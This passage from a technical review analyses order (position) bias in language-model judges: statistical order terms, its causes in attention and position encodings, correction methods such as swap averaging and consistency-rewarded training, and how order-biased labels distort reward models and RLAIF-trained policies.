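Either way, the average shift is small. A system that always came second would gain at most 0.33 on one that always came first. The full correction reversed the ranking of about 10% of system pairs, but it also adjusted for answer length and for GPT-4's bias toward OpenAI's models. That bias was 0.411, so position probably caused only a small part of the reversals.

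Xu and colleagues fitted a separate order term, equal to b, for each of 15 judges. The judges compared answers to factual questions, built from different mixtures of true and false statements. The shifts ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to 1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Three of these judges also appear in the study by Zhang and colleagues, so their order shifts can be set side by side:

| Judge | Factual answers | News summaries |
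|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no order shift on the factual answers and an extreme one on the summaries. The prompts and statistical methods also differed, so the material may not be the only cause. Either way, a developer can't measure b once for each judge and reuse it elsewhere.

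A judge with a large shift can still be useful. Claude Opus 4.8 had b = 1.36 and still identified all five of the best answers in the one set of 30 it judged. The data included every pair in both orders, and the best answers were clearly better than the rest.

### Order shifts that depend on quality

If a judge gives the two positions unequal weight, as the sensation-weighting model describes for people, the order shift changes with the overall quality of the pair. A term for the pair's average score can represent this:

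log-odds that the first-shown answer wins = λ_f − λ_s + b₀ + b₁(λ_f + λ_s) / 2

If b₁ is zero, the order shift is constant. Otherwise, the first answer's score has weight 1 + b₁/2 and the second's has weight 1 − b₁/2.

The judge in the earlier example, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, has b₀ = −2 and b₁ = 0.4. Its order shift is −0.8 for two answers of quality 3, zero at quality 5 and 0.8 at quality 7. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of good and poor pairs, a constant term fitted to all of them will be about zero and won't correct the shift in either group. If X and Y both have quality 7 and X comes first in 80% of their comparisons, X wins 61% of them, and its estimated quality is still 0.46 higher than Y's, although the two are equal.

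Glickman proposed the same kind of term for chess, on the theory that stronger players make better use of the white pieces. He fitted it to 24,888 games from the US Chess Open between 2006 and 2019. The parameter for the dependence on strength, which is twice b₁, was 0.037, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.074. Among games that were not drawn, white won 54.5% between two average players and 55.4% between two strong players. White's strength had about 1.02 times the weight of black's, compared with 1.5 times in the example above.

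The evidence for this dependence in chess is weak. The interval only just reaches zero, and Glickman describes an earlier analysis of 11,802 decisive games between masters as less conclusive.

He also compared models using the deviance information criterion, on which lower is better. The full model scored 43,821, a model with no advantage for white 43,956, and a model with a constant advantage for white 44,086. The estimated advantage was far from zero, so it is odd that leaving it out scored better than including a constant one. The scores may be unreliable for this purpose.

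GPT-4o-mini's choices between colours suggest that the dependence could be much stronger in AI judges. But *DIAL*, Katoch, Xu, Zhang and their colleagues did not include a term for average quality in any of the models they fitted to AI judges.

Once this term is added, shifting every score by the same amount changes the model's predictions unless b₀ changes too. Analysts should therefore state the quality level at which they report the order shift.

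The second difficulty is that judges normally compare answers to the same prompt, so no comparison links answers to different prompts. Fitting a model to these verdicts can't show whether one prompt's answers are better overall than another's. The analyst would have to use scores for whole systems or have a judge rate each answer separately.

### Studies of AI preferences

Researchers also use Thurstonian scaling to study what language models prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks models to choose between outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. It treats each outcome's utility as normally distributed and estimates its mean and variance from the choices. The scaling model has no order term, so researchers have to deal with order effects when they collect or combine the choices.

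Averaging the two orders before fitting such a model can give misleading results. Suppose one outcome leads by 1 standard deviation of the noise and the order shift b′ is 2 standard deviations. The preferred outcome wins 99.9% of the time when it comes first and 15.9% when it comes second, an average of 57.9%. Without the order effect, it would win 84.1% of the time. Because the variances are free to change, the model could fit the 57.9% with a lead about a fifth as large, or with the same lead and about five times as much noise. A strong order effect could therefore be mistaken for near-indifference or an uncertain preference.

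*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the same model to 144 scenarios. It presented each of the 10,296 possible pairs ten times and used each scenario's share of the ten choices. Comparing every pair creates many loops of three, so researchers who recorded which option came first could estimate an order term from the existing data, even if every pair had appeared in only one order.

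These studies evaluate their models mainly by accuracy or rankings. *How AI Systems Think About Education* measures how often the model predicts the more popular choice. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) checks whether the fitted utility rises with the number of people or animals saved, and reports an average rank correlation of 0.9998. Both are reasonable tests of consistency but reveal little about order effects. When each option comes first equally often, a constant order shift changes the size of a preference but not its direction, so a model could pass both tests even if its utilities were badly distorted.

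### Checking the order term

Fitting b by maximum likelihood forces the predicted number of first choices to equal the observed number, even when the order shift varies widely between pairs. A match in the overall share of first choices is therefore not evidence that the model fits.

Comparing the likelihood with and without b is a more informative check. In the example with 1,000 comparisons of two equal answers, adding b raises twice the log-likelihood by 143. If there were no order effect, the increase would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

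An analyst can also test predictions on new data. When Zhang and colleagues fixed β at zero, the typical probability that their model assigned to the labels of a new pair fell by about 42% in the simulation and by about 12% on real news summaries judged by GPT-4o-mini.

Repeated verdicts by the same judge on the same pair are not independent, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. *DIAL* groups these verdicts when it calculates uncertainty. In its simulations, the resulting 95% intervals for score differences contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals that ignored the grouping became less reliable as the number of AI judgments grew.

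These tests show whether an order term helps, but a constant term can improve the fit and still be wrong. To find out, the analyst can sort the pairs by average quality and compare predicted and observed first choices within each group. The table does this for the judge with weights of 1.2 and 0.8, using equal numbers of pairs at each level:

| Quality of both answers | First choices observed | First choices predicted by a constant term |
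|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 50% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 69% | 50% |
| All pairs | 50% | 50% |

The total matches perfectly, while the groups at either end are wrong by 19 percentage points. Adding b₁ would remove these errors.

The analyst should also group the pairs by the difference in quality between the two answers and check the model's errors in each group. JEV's bias towards the second answer shrank faster as this difference grew than a constant shift allows, so a constant term would overpredict the order effect on pairs where one answer is much better. If the errors are small in every group, a constant shift describes the data well but may not be the true cause. Guessing between near-equal answers can produce almost the same pattern on the log-odds scale, and only a tie option can distinguish the two explanations.

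When some pairs appear in both orders, the analyst can also check the model by estimating b twice, once from those pairs and once from loops of pairs that appear in a single order. If the two estimates differ by more than chance allows, either the order shift varies between pairs or the items don't fit on one scale.

A related check tests for strong stochastic transitivity (*Models for Paired Comparison Data*, 2012). If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's win rate against C should be at least the higher of those two rates. Every plain Bradley–Terry model has this property, but an order shift can break it in data where each pair appears in only one order.

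Suppose that A leads B by 0.2, B leads C by 0.2, and b = 1. If the judge sees A before B, B before C and C before A, then A beats B 77% of the time and B beats C 77% of the time, but A beats C only 35% of the time, which violates strong transitivity. Subtracting b from each first-shown item's log-odds changes these figures to 55%, 55% and 60%, which removes the violation. Averaging data from both orders distorts the sizes of the leads, but a transitivity check would not reveal this, because averaging under a constant shift preserves strong transitivity.

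## Sources of the order effect inside a language model and attempts to remove it there

An order term corrects verdicts after a judge has given them, and the developer has to estimate it again for each judge and task. Changing the judge itself could avoid this repeated estimation, and would also help when each pair appears in only one order. Some changes target a particular cause, such as the direction in which the model processes text or its bias toward a label. Others train the judge to give the same verdict in both orders, though that verdict can still be wrong.

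### Causal attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens to each token. The model scores the relevance of each one, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines the information in those proportions. In most language models attention is causal, which means that a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

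Causal attention treats the two answers differently. If each is 300 tokens long, every layer has 90,000 possible links from the second answer back to the first and none in the other direction. The model therefore processes the first answer without any information from the second. Only text that comes after both answers, including the verdict, can draw on both in full. Swapping the answers changes the computation, and the design doesn't guarantee the same result.

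A toy example shows that the direction of reading can by itself favor the first answer. The question, the first answer, the second answer and the verdict are one token each, and every token gives equal weight to itself and everything before it. After one layer, each answer supplies 25% of the verdict's content. In the second layer, the verdict also picks up what the second answer took from the first, so the first answer's share is 27% and the second's is 15%. After a third layer, the shares are 20% and 6%, and most of the rest comes from the question.

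Real models learn unequal attention weights and carry each token's own content forward from layer to layer, so their shares will differ. A larger share may make an answer's quality count for more, rather than making the judge favour that answer. In that case, the judge will weight the two positions unequally, as the models Yin and colleagues tested seemed to do. Causal attention could explain their results, but so could biases learned in training.

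### Position encodings

Models also need to represent the distance between tokens. Many use rotary encodings, which rotate the vectors used to compute each attention score by an angle that depends on the token's position. This makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens, and it tends to fall as the distance grows. A simpler method subtracts a fixed penalty from the score for every token of distance. If the penalty is 1/256 and each answer is 300 tokens long, a token in the first answer gets 31% of the weight of an equally relevant token at the same point in the second.

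These encodings can favour the second answer because it is closer to the verdict, while causal attention favoured the first answer in the toy example. The balance between the two effects could differ from model to model, which would fit the finding that some judges favour the first answer and others the second. But if distance were the main cause, the order effect should depend strongly on answer length, and in the study by Shi and colleagues it hardly did.

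### Separating label from position

When a template always calls the first answer A, the order shift b is the sum of a position preference r and a label preference a. An experimenter can separate the two by crossing label with position, so that each answer appears in both positions under both labels. Suppose answer X is better than answer Y by d = 1, and the judge has r = −0.9 and a = 0.5.

| Arrangement | Log-odds that X wins | Value |
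|---|---|---|
| X first, labelled A | d + r + a | 0.6 |
| X second, labelled B | d − r − a | 1.4 |
| X first, labelled B | d + r − a | −0.4 |
| X second, labelled A | d − r + a | 2.4 |

The average of the four values is d. X averages 0.1 when it comes first and 1.9 when it comes second, and r is half the difference. X averages 1.5 when labelled A and 0.5 when labelled B, and a is half that difference. An ordinary swap uses only the first two rows and gives b = −0.4, because the bias towards label A offsets more than half of the bias towards the second position.

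The table also lets us check whether the two preferences simply add up. If they do, the first two values and the last two should have the same sum, which is 2 here. The sums could differ because a list starting with B is unusual text, so a pair of neutral names is better for this test than letters.

Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* describes tests by the Collective Intelligence Project in which judges, across eight models, chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Abstract labels such as "ID_123" reduced the lean by 4 to 7 percentage points, though a clear preference often remained. If that reduction applies to the average lean of 11 points above an even split, the usual labels caused between about a third and two thirds of it. This estimate is rough because the new labels can introduce their own preferences, which can only be detected by testing each label in both positions. The same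 test would show whether position or label caused Claude Haiku 4.5's strong lean on news summaries.

### Consistency without accuracy

Studies of attempts to correct a judge's order effect often report how many pairs the judge gets right in both orders. This count depends on consistency as well as accuracy, so it can rise when the judge only becomes more consistent between orders. The table shows three judges whose verdicts are unrelated to quality.

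| How the judge chooses | Swap consistency | Right in both orders | Accuracy averaged over the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first answer | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A new coin toss each time | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always the longer answer, when length is unrelated to quality | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last column, accuracy, shows that all three are guessing. If a judge always picks a winner, its accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right in both orders plus half the share on which its verdict changes with the order. Making these changing verdicts consistent therefore raises accuracy only if the judge settles on the right answer more than half the time.

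### Telling the judge to ignore order

The simplest intervention is to add an instruction to the prompt. Padolsey found that when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)", telling judges to avoid position biases made them choose the second option over five percentage points more often. The same instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup that had been more balanced without such an instruction, judges given one chose option A only 26.6% of the time, an order shift of about −1.0 if the options were equally good.

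An instruction like this doesn't specify the direction or size of the model's bias, so attempts to compensate can overshoot or go in the wrong direction. The figures are choice rates, so they don't show how accuracy changed. A developer would have to test such an instruction with the exact labels and model they plan to use.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Written reasoning could weaken the effect of causal attention because the model writes it after reading both answers. The model can then restate the first answer's strengths and faults in light of the second, which it could not do while reading the first. But a judge that always discusses answer A first in its reasoning could create a new order effect.

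*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller order effects in models built for reasoning. Its position test uses 500 pairs of answers with human preference labels. Each judge sees the better answer first, then sees the pair in reverse order, and the test counts how many correct verdicts become wrong. The figure was 7.9% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.1% for OpenAI's o4-mini and 9.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between 15% and 53% for the other eight judges. The models differ in much more than reasoning, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

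The same test shows how misleading accuracy in a single order can be. With the better answer first, the small model Qwen3-8B was right on 86.4% of pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 79.6%. After the swap, Qwen3-8B lost 45.8% of its correct verdicts, so it was right in both orders on only about 47% of pairs, compared with 72% for Claude. The measure also misses errors caused by a bias towards the second answer, because those occur before the swap.

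In a more controlled comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B to give its verdict directly and another to copy reasoning written by GPT-4o, then put both through the same further training. Twelve kinds of bias, including position, could overturn 10.8% of correct verdicts in the version with reasoning, compared with 14.3% in the version without it. Accuracy on unaltered pairs hardly changed, at 72.1% against 72.9%. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions where one answer is right and the other wrong, reasoning raised the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders from 45.4% to 49.7%. Reasoning copied from DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.0 Flash also reduced the effect of the biases but lowered the JudgeBench score to 42.3% and 40.6% respectively, so the kind of reasoning a judge learns seems to matter as much as whether it reasons at all.

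In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a test of 650 questions with six answers each, in which the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. When they raised the reasoning setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from low to high, its judgments contradicted each other slightly less often.

A fixed rubric helped more. The judge first wrote its own criteria for a question and then applied them to all 15 pairs of answers, which cut contradictions between the two orders by 16.1%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise change their criteria from pair to pair. The rubric keeps the criteria fixed even if they are bad, so the judge could have become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

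More discussion can also make verdicts less consistent. When several copies of Qwen3-4B debated each verdict in different roles, the share of contradictory pairs rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on answers of clearly different quality. The larger Qwen3-30B also became less consistent on those answers, but more consistent on answers of similar quality.

### Subtracting an estimated preference

A developer who can see the label probabilities can correct the judge's output without changing the model. The developer estimates the order bias, b, from a sample of pairs shown in both orders, then subtracts it from the log-odds of every new pair. If b is −0.8 and the judge gives the first answer log-odds of −0.3, the corrected value is 0.5, or a 62% preference for that answer. After the initial sample, each pair needs only one call.

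This correction does not change the judge's preference d, so it cannot make verdicts consistent across orders by introducing a new irrelevant cue. If b is constant, every verdict that changed with the order now goes to the answer the judge prefers, and accuracy depends on how good those preferences are.

Subtracting a pooled order shift works badly if the shift varies. For GPT-4o-mini's choices between colours, subtracting the pooled shift of 0.4 would leave a shift of 3.5 for the best colours and move the shift for the worst further from zero, from −1.3 to −1.7.

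Subtracting only the label preference can also increase the order effect. The judge in the crossing example has a position preference of −0.9 and a label preference of 0.5, which partly cancel. Removing the label preference would change its order shift from −0.4 to −0.9. New labels and instructions may have such unpredictable effects partly because they can disturb this kind of cancellation, which an ordinary swap does not detect.

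### Changing the attention pattern

A developer with access to a model's weights can make the model process both answers in the same way by making two changes. The first change blocks the second answer from attending to the first, so that the model processes each answer with only the question as context. (Letting each answer attend to the other would also be symmetric.) The second change gives both answers the same position numbers, as if each came directly after the question.

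The verdict then draws on two blocks of text that differ only in content and labels. Attention computes a weighted sum of information from all the tokens it can access, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In the toy example, blocking the link between the answers changes their shares of the verdict's content after two layers from 27% and 15% to 19% each.

This removes the position preference r completely but does not affect the label preference a. The judge in the crossing example would still lean by 0.5 towards whichever answer is called A. If the labels stay fixed to the positions, swapping the answers would still reveal an order effect, now in the opposite direction. Any reasoning the judge writes afterwards is ordinary text with its own order.

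Removing the order effect this way could also make the judge less accurate. The model was not trained with this attention pattern, and blocking attention between the answers prevents it from comparing them as it reads. A developer would have to test the altered judge on pairs where the better answer is known, because its verdicts would be perfectly consistent across orders even if it had become much worse at judging.

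### Training on both orders

Retraining can target the order effect whatever its cause. The simplest method balances the training data so that the better answer comes first in half of the examples. A stronger method includes every pair twice, once in each order.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, compared both recipes with their own method. They trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs of right and wrong answers to reasoning problems, using a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The judge writes many verdicts on the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

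When a dataset includes both orders of a pair, GRPO still treats them as unrelated prompts. The new method puts them in one group, with 16 verdicts from each order. For each verdict, it calculates how many standard deviations the reward is above or below the average, first among verdicts from the same order and then among all 32, and adds the two results.

Suppose the judge is right all 16 times when the better answer comes first and 4 out of 16 times when it comes second. Within the first order, every verdict has the same reward, so ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from it. Within the second order, a right verdict scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. Adding the comparison across all 32 verdicts changes these scores to 2.51 and −1.87, so the penalty for an error in the weak order is about three times as large.

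The next table shows results on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs, and ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 pairs that Xu and colleagues built. The last two columns follow from the published figures for consistency and pairs judged correctly in both orders.

| Benchmark and training | Swap consistency | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Accuracy averaged over the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
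| JudgeBench, before training | 68.9% | 49.1% | 19.7% | 64.7% |
| JudgeBench, balanced data | 73.4% | 52.0% | 21.4% | 65.3% |
| JudgeBench, every pair twice | 77.7% | 51.7% | 26.0% | 62.9% |
| JudgeBench, linked orders | 81.1% | 56.9% | 24.3% | 66.3% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, before training | 68.6% | 37.7% | 30.9% | 53.4% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, balanced data | 75.5% | 41.3% | 34.2% | 53.6% |
| ReasoningJudgeBench, every pair twice | 78.0% | 42.0% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
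| ReasoningJudgeBench, linked orders | 80.5% | 45.0% | 35.5% | 54.8% |

Including every pair twice made the judge more consistent but slightly less accurate on both benchmarks. On JudgeBench, consistency rose by about nine points, and more than two thirds of that came from extra pairs judged wrongly both times. Linking the orders worked better, raising consistency by about 12 points on each benchmark, with a little over 60% of the increase coming from pairs judged correctly both times. The headline measure, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, rose by 7 to 8 points, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 and 1.4 points, so most of the headline gain came from the judge agreeing with itself more often.

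The training also lowered the judge's score from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, though it raised the score from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries.

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples designed to trigger all 12 of their biases at once. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the share of correct verdicts that the biases could overturn from 26.9% to 10.8%, compared with 20.7% after the same training on ordinary data. But the judge trained on ordinary data got slightly more pairs right in both orders on all four general benchmarks, with 53.4% against 49.7% on JudgeBench.

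The specially trained judge was also more accurate on the altered pairs (77.4%) than on the unaltered ones (72.1%). The alterations usually add a misleading feature to the worse answer, or remove it from the better one, so the judge may have learned to treat such features as signs of a bad answer. The position examples put the worse answer first. Unless other examples balance them, they could replace the original order effect with a bias towards the second answer.

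*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of judgments instead. When the input is changed, for example by swapping the order or altering the formatting, the judge learns to prefer a judgment that stays the same over one that follows the change. The complete 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels on 76.8% of the pairs in one test set, compared with 75.7% for a version without this training stage. Because the stage covers several biases together, swapped orders may have contributed less than the gain of about one point, or more if training on the other changes reduced agreement.

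### Rewarding consistency

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, made consistency across the two answer orders part of the reward. They trained Llama models to reason and then choose between two answers, using 22,000 synthetic pairs in which one answer was deliberately worse. The judge earns a basic reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and a consistency reward of 1 only if it is right in both orders of the same pair.

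A judge cannot earn the consistency reward by being consistently wrong on a pair, but the reward still favours self-agreement. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 0.5 under the basic reward and 0 under the consistency reward, while one that always picks the longer answer averages 0.5 under both if length is unrelated to quality. The consistency reward therefore encourages the judge to replace position with any cue that stays with an answer when the order is swapped, even an irrelevant one, although the reward is highest when the judge tracks quality.

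Whitehouse and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter judges on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of 12,700 pairs with known right answers. The accuracy below is the average of their results for the two orders.

| Training | PPE: verdict changed | PPE: right in both orders | PPE: accuracy | JudgeBench: verdict changed | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
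| None | 44.1% | 30.2% | 54.4% | 37.4% | 32.3% | 54.9% |
| One random order per pair | 36.7% | 38.3% | 58.0% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 53.9% |
| Both orders | 36.8% | 39.1% | 58.8% | 27.7% | 42.0% | 57.3% |
| Both orders, consistency reward | 28.7% | 43.9% | 58.3% | 26.0% | 45.4% | 58.5% |

On PPE Correctness, training on both orders did not reduce order flips. The consistency reward cut them by eight points, but accuracy stayed about the same. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by 1.2 points, or about four pairs out of 350.

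The judge trained with the reward also still had a clear order bias on JudgeBench. It was right on 52.3% of pairs in one order and 64.6% in the other. In about three quarters of the pairs where its verdict still changed with the order, it was right only in the second of these orders. Random changes would have split evenly between the two. The judge trained on both orders without the reward had a gap of almost the same size in the opposite direction.

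A more consistent judge is not always more accurate. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained on the same pairs, changed only 25.7% of its verdicts on PPE Correctness when the order of the responses was swapped, fewer than any other pairwise judge of its size in the study. But its accuracy was about 53%, slightly below that of the untrained model.

Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores one answer at a time, so it cannot have an order effect within a pair. It was about as accurate as their pairwise judge with the consistency reward. The small version was right on 53.8% of PPE Correctness pairs and gave equal scores on 9.4%. If ties count as half right, its accuracy is 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge's 58.3%. Comparing the 53.8% with the pairwise judge's 43.9% therefore overstates the difference. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge was slightly more accurate,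 at 72.6% against 71.9%.

Using a larger model improved accuracy more than any of these methods. The 70-billion-parameter pairwise judge, trained on both orders without the consistency reward, was about 14 points more accurate than the small one on PPE Correctness, and it changed 21.9% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places.

*ConsistRM* (2026) trains a judge without human preference labels, partly by rewarding the judge for consistent answers and critiques. Such a reward includes no outside check on whether a consistent verdict is correct, so its value depends on the judge being right more often than wrong from the start.

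Feng and colleagues defend consistency as a stand-in for accuracy. Across 13 models, those that contradicted themselves more also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But these models differ in general ability, which improves both consistency and accuracy. So the correlation can hold across these models and still break down once training rewards consistency directly, as the results on PPE Correctness suggest.

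Perfect consistency may not be the right target. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that even a well-calibrated judge will often contradict itself on close pairs. If people prefer one answer 55% of the time, a judge that samples its verdicts with the same probability will pick the same answer in both orders only 50.5% of the time, even with no order effect. Training it to be consistent every time would push its probability of choosing either answer towards 0 or 1, so its verdicts would no longer show that the answers were nearly equal.

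## What a reward model learns from order-affected labels

Verdicts on nearly equal answers matter most when developers use them as training labels. A reward model learns how much better one answer is from how strongly the labels favour it, so an order effect in the labels can change the rewards used to train another model, called the policy. How much harm this does depends mainly on how the developer chose which answer came first.

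### From labels to rewards

A reward model reads one answer at a time and gives it a score r. To train it, the developer takes two answers to the same prompt and a label p, the probability that answer 1 is better. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy loss

loss = −p · ln σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − p) · ln σ(r₂ − r₁)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A hard label sets p to 1 or 0, while a soft label can take any value in between. If many similar pairs have an average label of p̄, the loss is lowest when

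r₁ − r₂ = ln(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

The gap between the two rewards is therefore the log-odds of the average label.

Such a model cannot represent an order effect, because its probabilities that answer 1 beats answer 2 and that answer 2 beats answer 1 always add up to 1. The judge from the earlier example, with d = 1 and b = 2, picks the better answer with probability 0.95 when it comes first, and the worse answer with probability 0.73 when it comes first. These add up to 1.68, so the reward model cannot match both. Training produces a compromise that depends on how often each order occurred in the labels.

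The policy then learns to raise its average reward, minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting behaviour. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of giving one answer over another by e^(gap/β). Suppose a policy can give only these two answers and starts by giving each half the time. With β = 0.5, the results are:

| Labels | Average label for the better answer | Reward gap | Better answer's share after training |
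|---|---|---|---|
| No order shift | 0.73 | 1 | 88% |
| b = 2, random order | 0.61 | 0.45 | 71% |
| b = 2, better answer always first | 0.95 | 3 | 99.8% |
| b = 2, better answer always second | 0.27 | −1 | 12% |

### Order unrelated to the answers

If the order is random, or every pair appears in both orders, the reward model still ranks the two answers correctly, but averaging probabilities over the two orders shrinks the gap it learns between them.

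A smaller gap has the same effect on the policy as a larger β, so a developer could offset it here by lowering β from 0.5 to about 0.23. Some training methods do this automatically. GRPO, for instance, divides the rewards in a group by their standard deviation, so halving every reward has no effect. The size of the gap also matters little when the penalty is weak. With the weights Lee and colleagues used, 0.95 for the reward and 0.05 for the penalty, the better answer would have a share above 99.9% at the optimum with either gap.

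With one sampled verdict per pair, the reward model still needs several times as many labels as it would without the order shift. Small differences also shrink proportionally more than large ones. If factual errors cause large differences and clumsy wording causes small ones, the reward model will give too little weight to wording.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) counts any difference between the AI's preference probabilities and people's as bias. By that definition, labels with shrunken margins are biased even if they always favour the right answer.

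### Order tied to the source of an answer

Order effects do much more harm when an answer's position depends on its source. Suppose a developer always shows a baseline model's answer first and a new model's answer second. If the new answer is better by 1, the labels favour the baseline's answer 73% of the time, and the reward model learns that the baseline's answer is better by 1.

A reward model isn't given the order, so it can learn this bonus only through features that distinguish the two sources. Suppose 80% of the baseline's answers and 20% of the new model's contain bulleted lists, and that the lists add nothing to quality. When only one of the two answers has a list, it's the baseline's 94% of the time. With b = 2 and answers of equal quality, the answer with the list wins about 84% of these comparisons. A reward model whose only feature is whether an answer has a list then gives lists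 a bonus of 1.63, which is more than it should give for a real improvement of 1. With β = 0.5, a policy that used lists half the time would end up using them 96% of the time.

The policy would then imitate the baseline's style only because of the baseline's position in the prompt. As with a ranking against a fixed baseline, more labels in the same order can't correct this. Randomising the order removes the link between style and position, so the bonus for lists in this example falls to zero. This makes it a valuable safeguard in training, although it leaves the margins too small.

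*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar argument about human raters whose state at the time of rating shifts their judgements. It notes that neural networks often tolerate random errors in labels, while systematic errors survive training and can become more visible once a policy optimises the reward. In one of its examples, a shift in preference from 0.50 to 0.53 gives a reward gap of only 0.12. Under the weights Lee and colleagues used, the optimal policy would still give the favoured kind of answer 91% of the time. Real training stops well short of that optimum, but strong optimisation clearly makes a shrunken margin less important and a small systematic bonus more important.

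### An order effect that varies with quality

If the order shift depends on the quality of the answers, the margins shrink by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose one answer is better by 1 on each of two prompts, but the judge has b = 0.5 on the first and b = 4 on the second. With both orders equally common, the reward gaps are 0.94 and 0.08. With β = 0.5, the policy would learn to give the better answer 87% of the time on the first and only 54% on the second.

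No single change to β can correct both. When the group has two answers, GRPO puts the two prompts back on the same scale by turning either gap into advantages of +1 and −1, but it also magnifies the reward model's mistakes. An error of 0.1 can reverse a gap of 0.08 but would hardly affect a gap of 0.94.

Yin and colleagues found that the order of the options shifted GPT-4o-mini's choices between colours most when both were good. This pattern would be especially inconvenient if a developer collected new labels from such a judge as the policy improved, because more and more pairs would fall in the range where the labels distinguish least.

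### How RLAIF pipelines handle order

Lee and colleagues set the early pattern in 2023 by judging every pair in both orders, averaging the two probability distributions and training the reward model on the resulting soft labels. They needed the second judgment because their judges' order effects were large and differed in direction. The largest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and in 94% of those cases it chose the first. The smallest version chose the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, almost always the second.

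*HRLAIF* (2024) also used both orders, but asked the judge to score each response and then averaged each response's scores to decide the winner. If coming first adds a fixed number of points to a score, averaging cancels that advantage exactly. Keeping only the winner then discards the margin between the two averages.

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 still judge each pair in both orders, but many now discard pairs on which the verdicts disagree. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a judge that writes its own criteria before comparing two answers. They kept only the pairs for which it picked the same winner in both orders and used them for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. Faulty labels affect DPO too, because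 its loss has the same form as the reward model's, with scores that come from the policy's own probabilities.

*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a system for ranking products in online shops, uses a panel of three judges. A judge abstains if it declares a tie or picks different products in the two orders, and otherwise it commits. The pipeline keeps a pair if all the judges that commit agree. Gemma-4-31B committed on 92.7% of the 10,511 released pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 66.1% and Qwen3.5-122B on 18.6%. All three committed on 1,843 pairs, or 18%. Discarding contradictory verdicts therefore changes how much each judge influences the labels as well as which pairs are kept, and here Gemma has the most influence.

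Other developers avoid comparisons. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge scored each candidate answer separately from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best answer with the worst. This rules out an order effect between answers. But they kept a pair for helpfulness training only if the scores differed by at least two points, so they still discarded close pairs.

### Soft labels, hard labels and discarded pairs

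The next table shows the reward gap each kind of label would produce for a judge with b = 2, on a close pair (d = 1) and a lopsided one (d = 3). These gaps hold if the reward model can fit each kind of pair exactly.

| Labels | Reward gap, d = 1 | Reward gap, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, log-odds averaged over both orders | 1 | 3 |
| Soft, probabilities averaged over both orders | 0.45 | 1.83 |
| Hard, sampled, one random order | 0.45 | 1.83 |
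| Hard, sampled, contradictions discarded | 2 | 6 |
| Hard, most probable letter, contradictions labelled 0.5 | 0 | No limit |
| Hard, most probable letter, contradictions discarded | No labels left | No limit |

Soft labels and sampled hard labels lead to the same gap in the long run, but a soft label carries more information per pair. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* found that the average judgment was more accurate than the most probable one in 92 of 120 comparisons, which supports using the whole distribution. Those comparisons tested the labels, not models trained on them.

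Soft labels help less if the judge reasons before choosing, as Lee and colleagues' judges did, because the probabilities then lie close to 0 or 1. If the judge's choice changes with the order, the two probabilities average to about 0.5, which trains the reward model to score the answers equally. Clamping the probabilities can have the same result. Bai and colleagues clamped them to between 40% and 60%, which keeps any reward gap below 0.41. If a developer applied that clamp before averaging the two orders, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27 would become 0.6 and 0.4, which average to 0.5 instead of 0.61.

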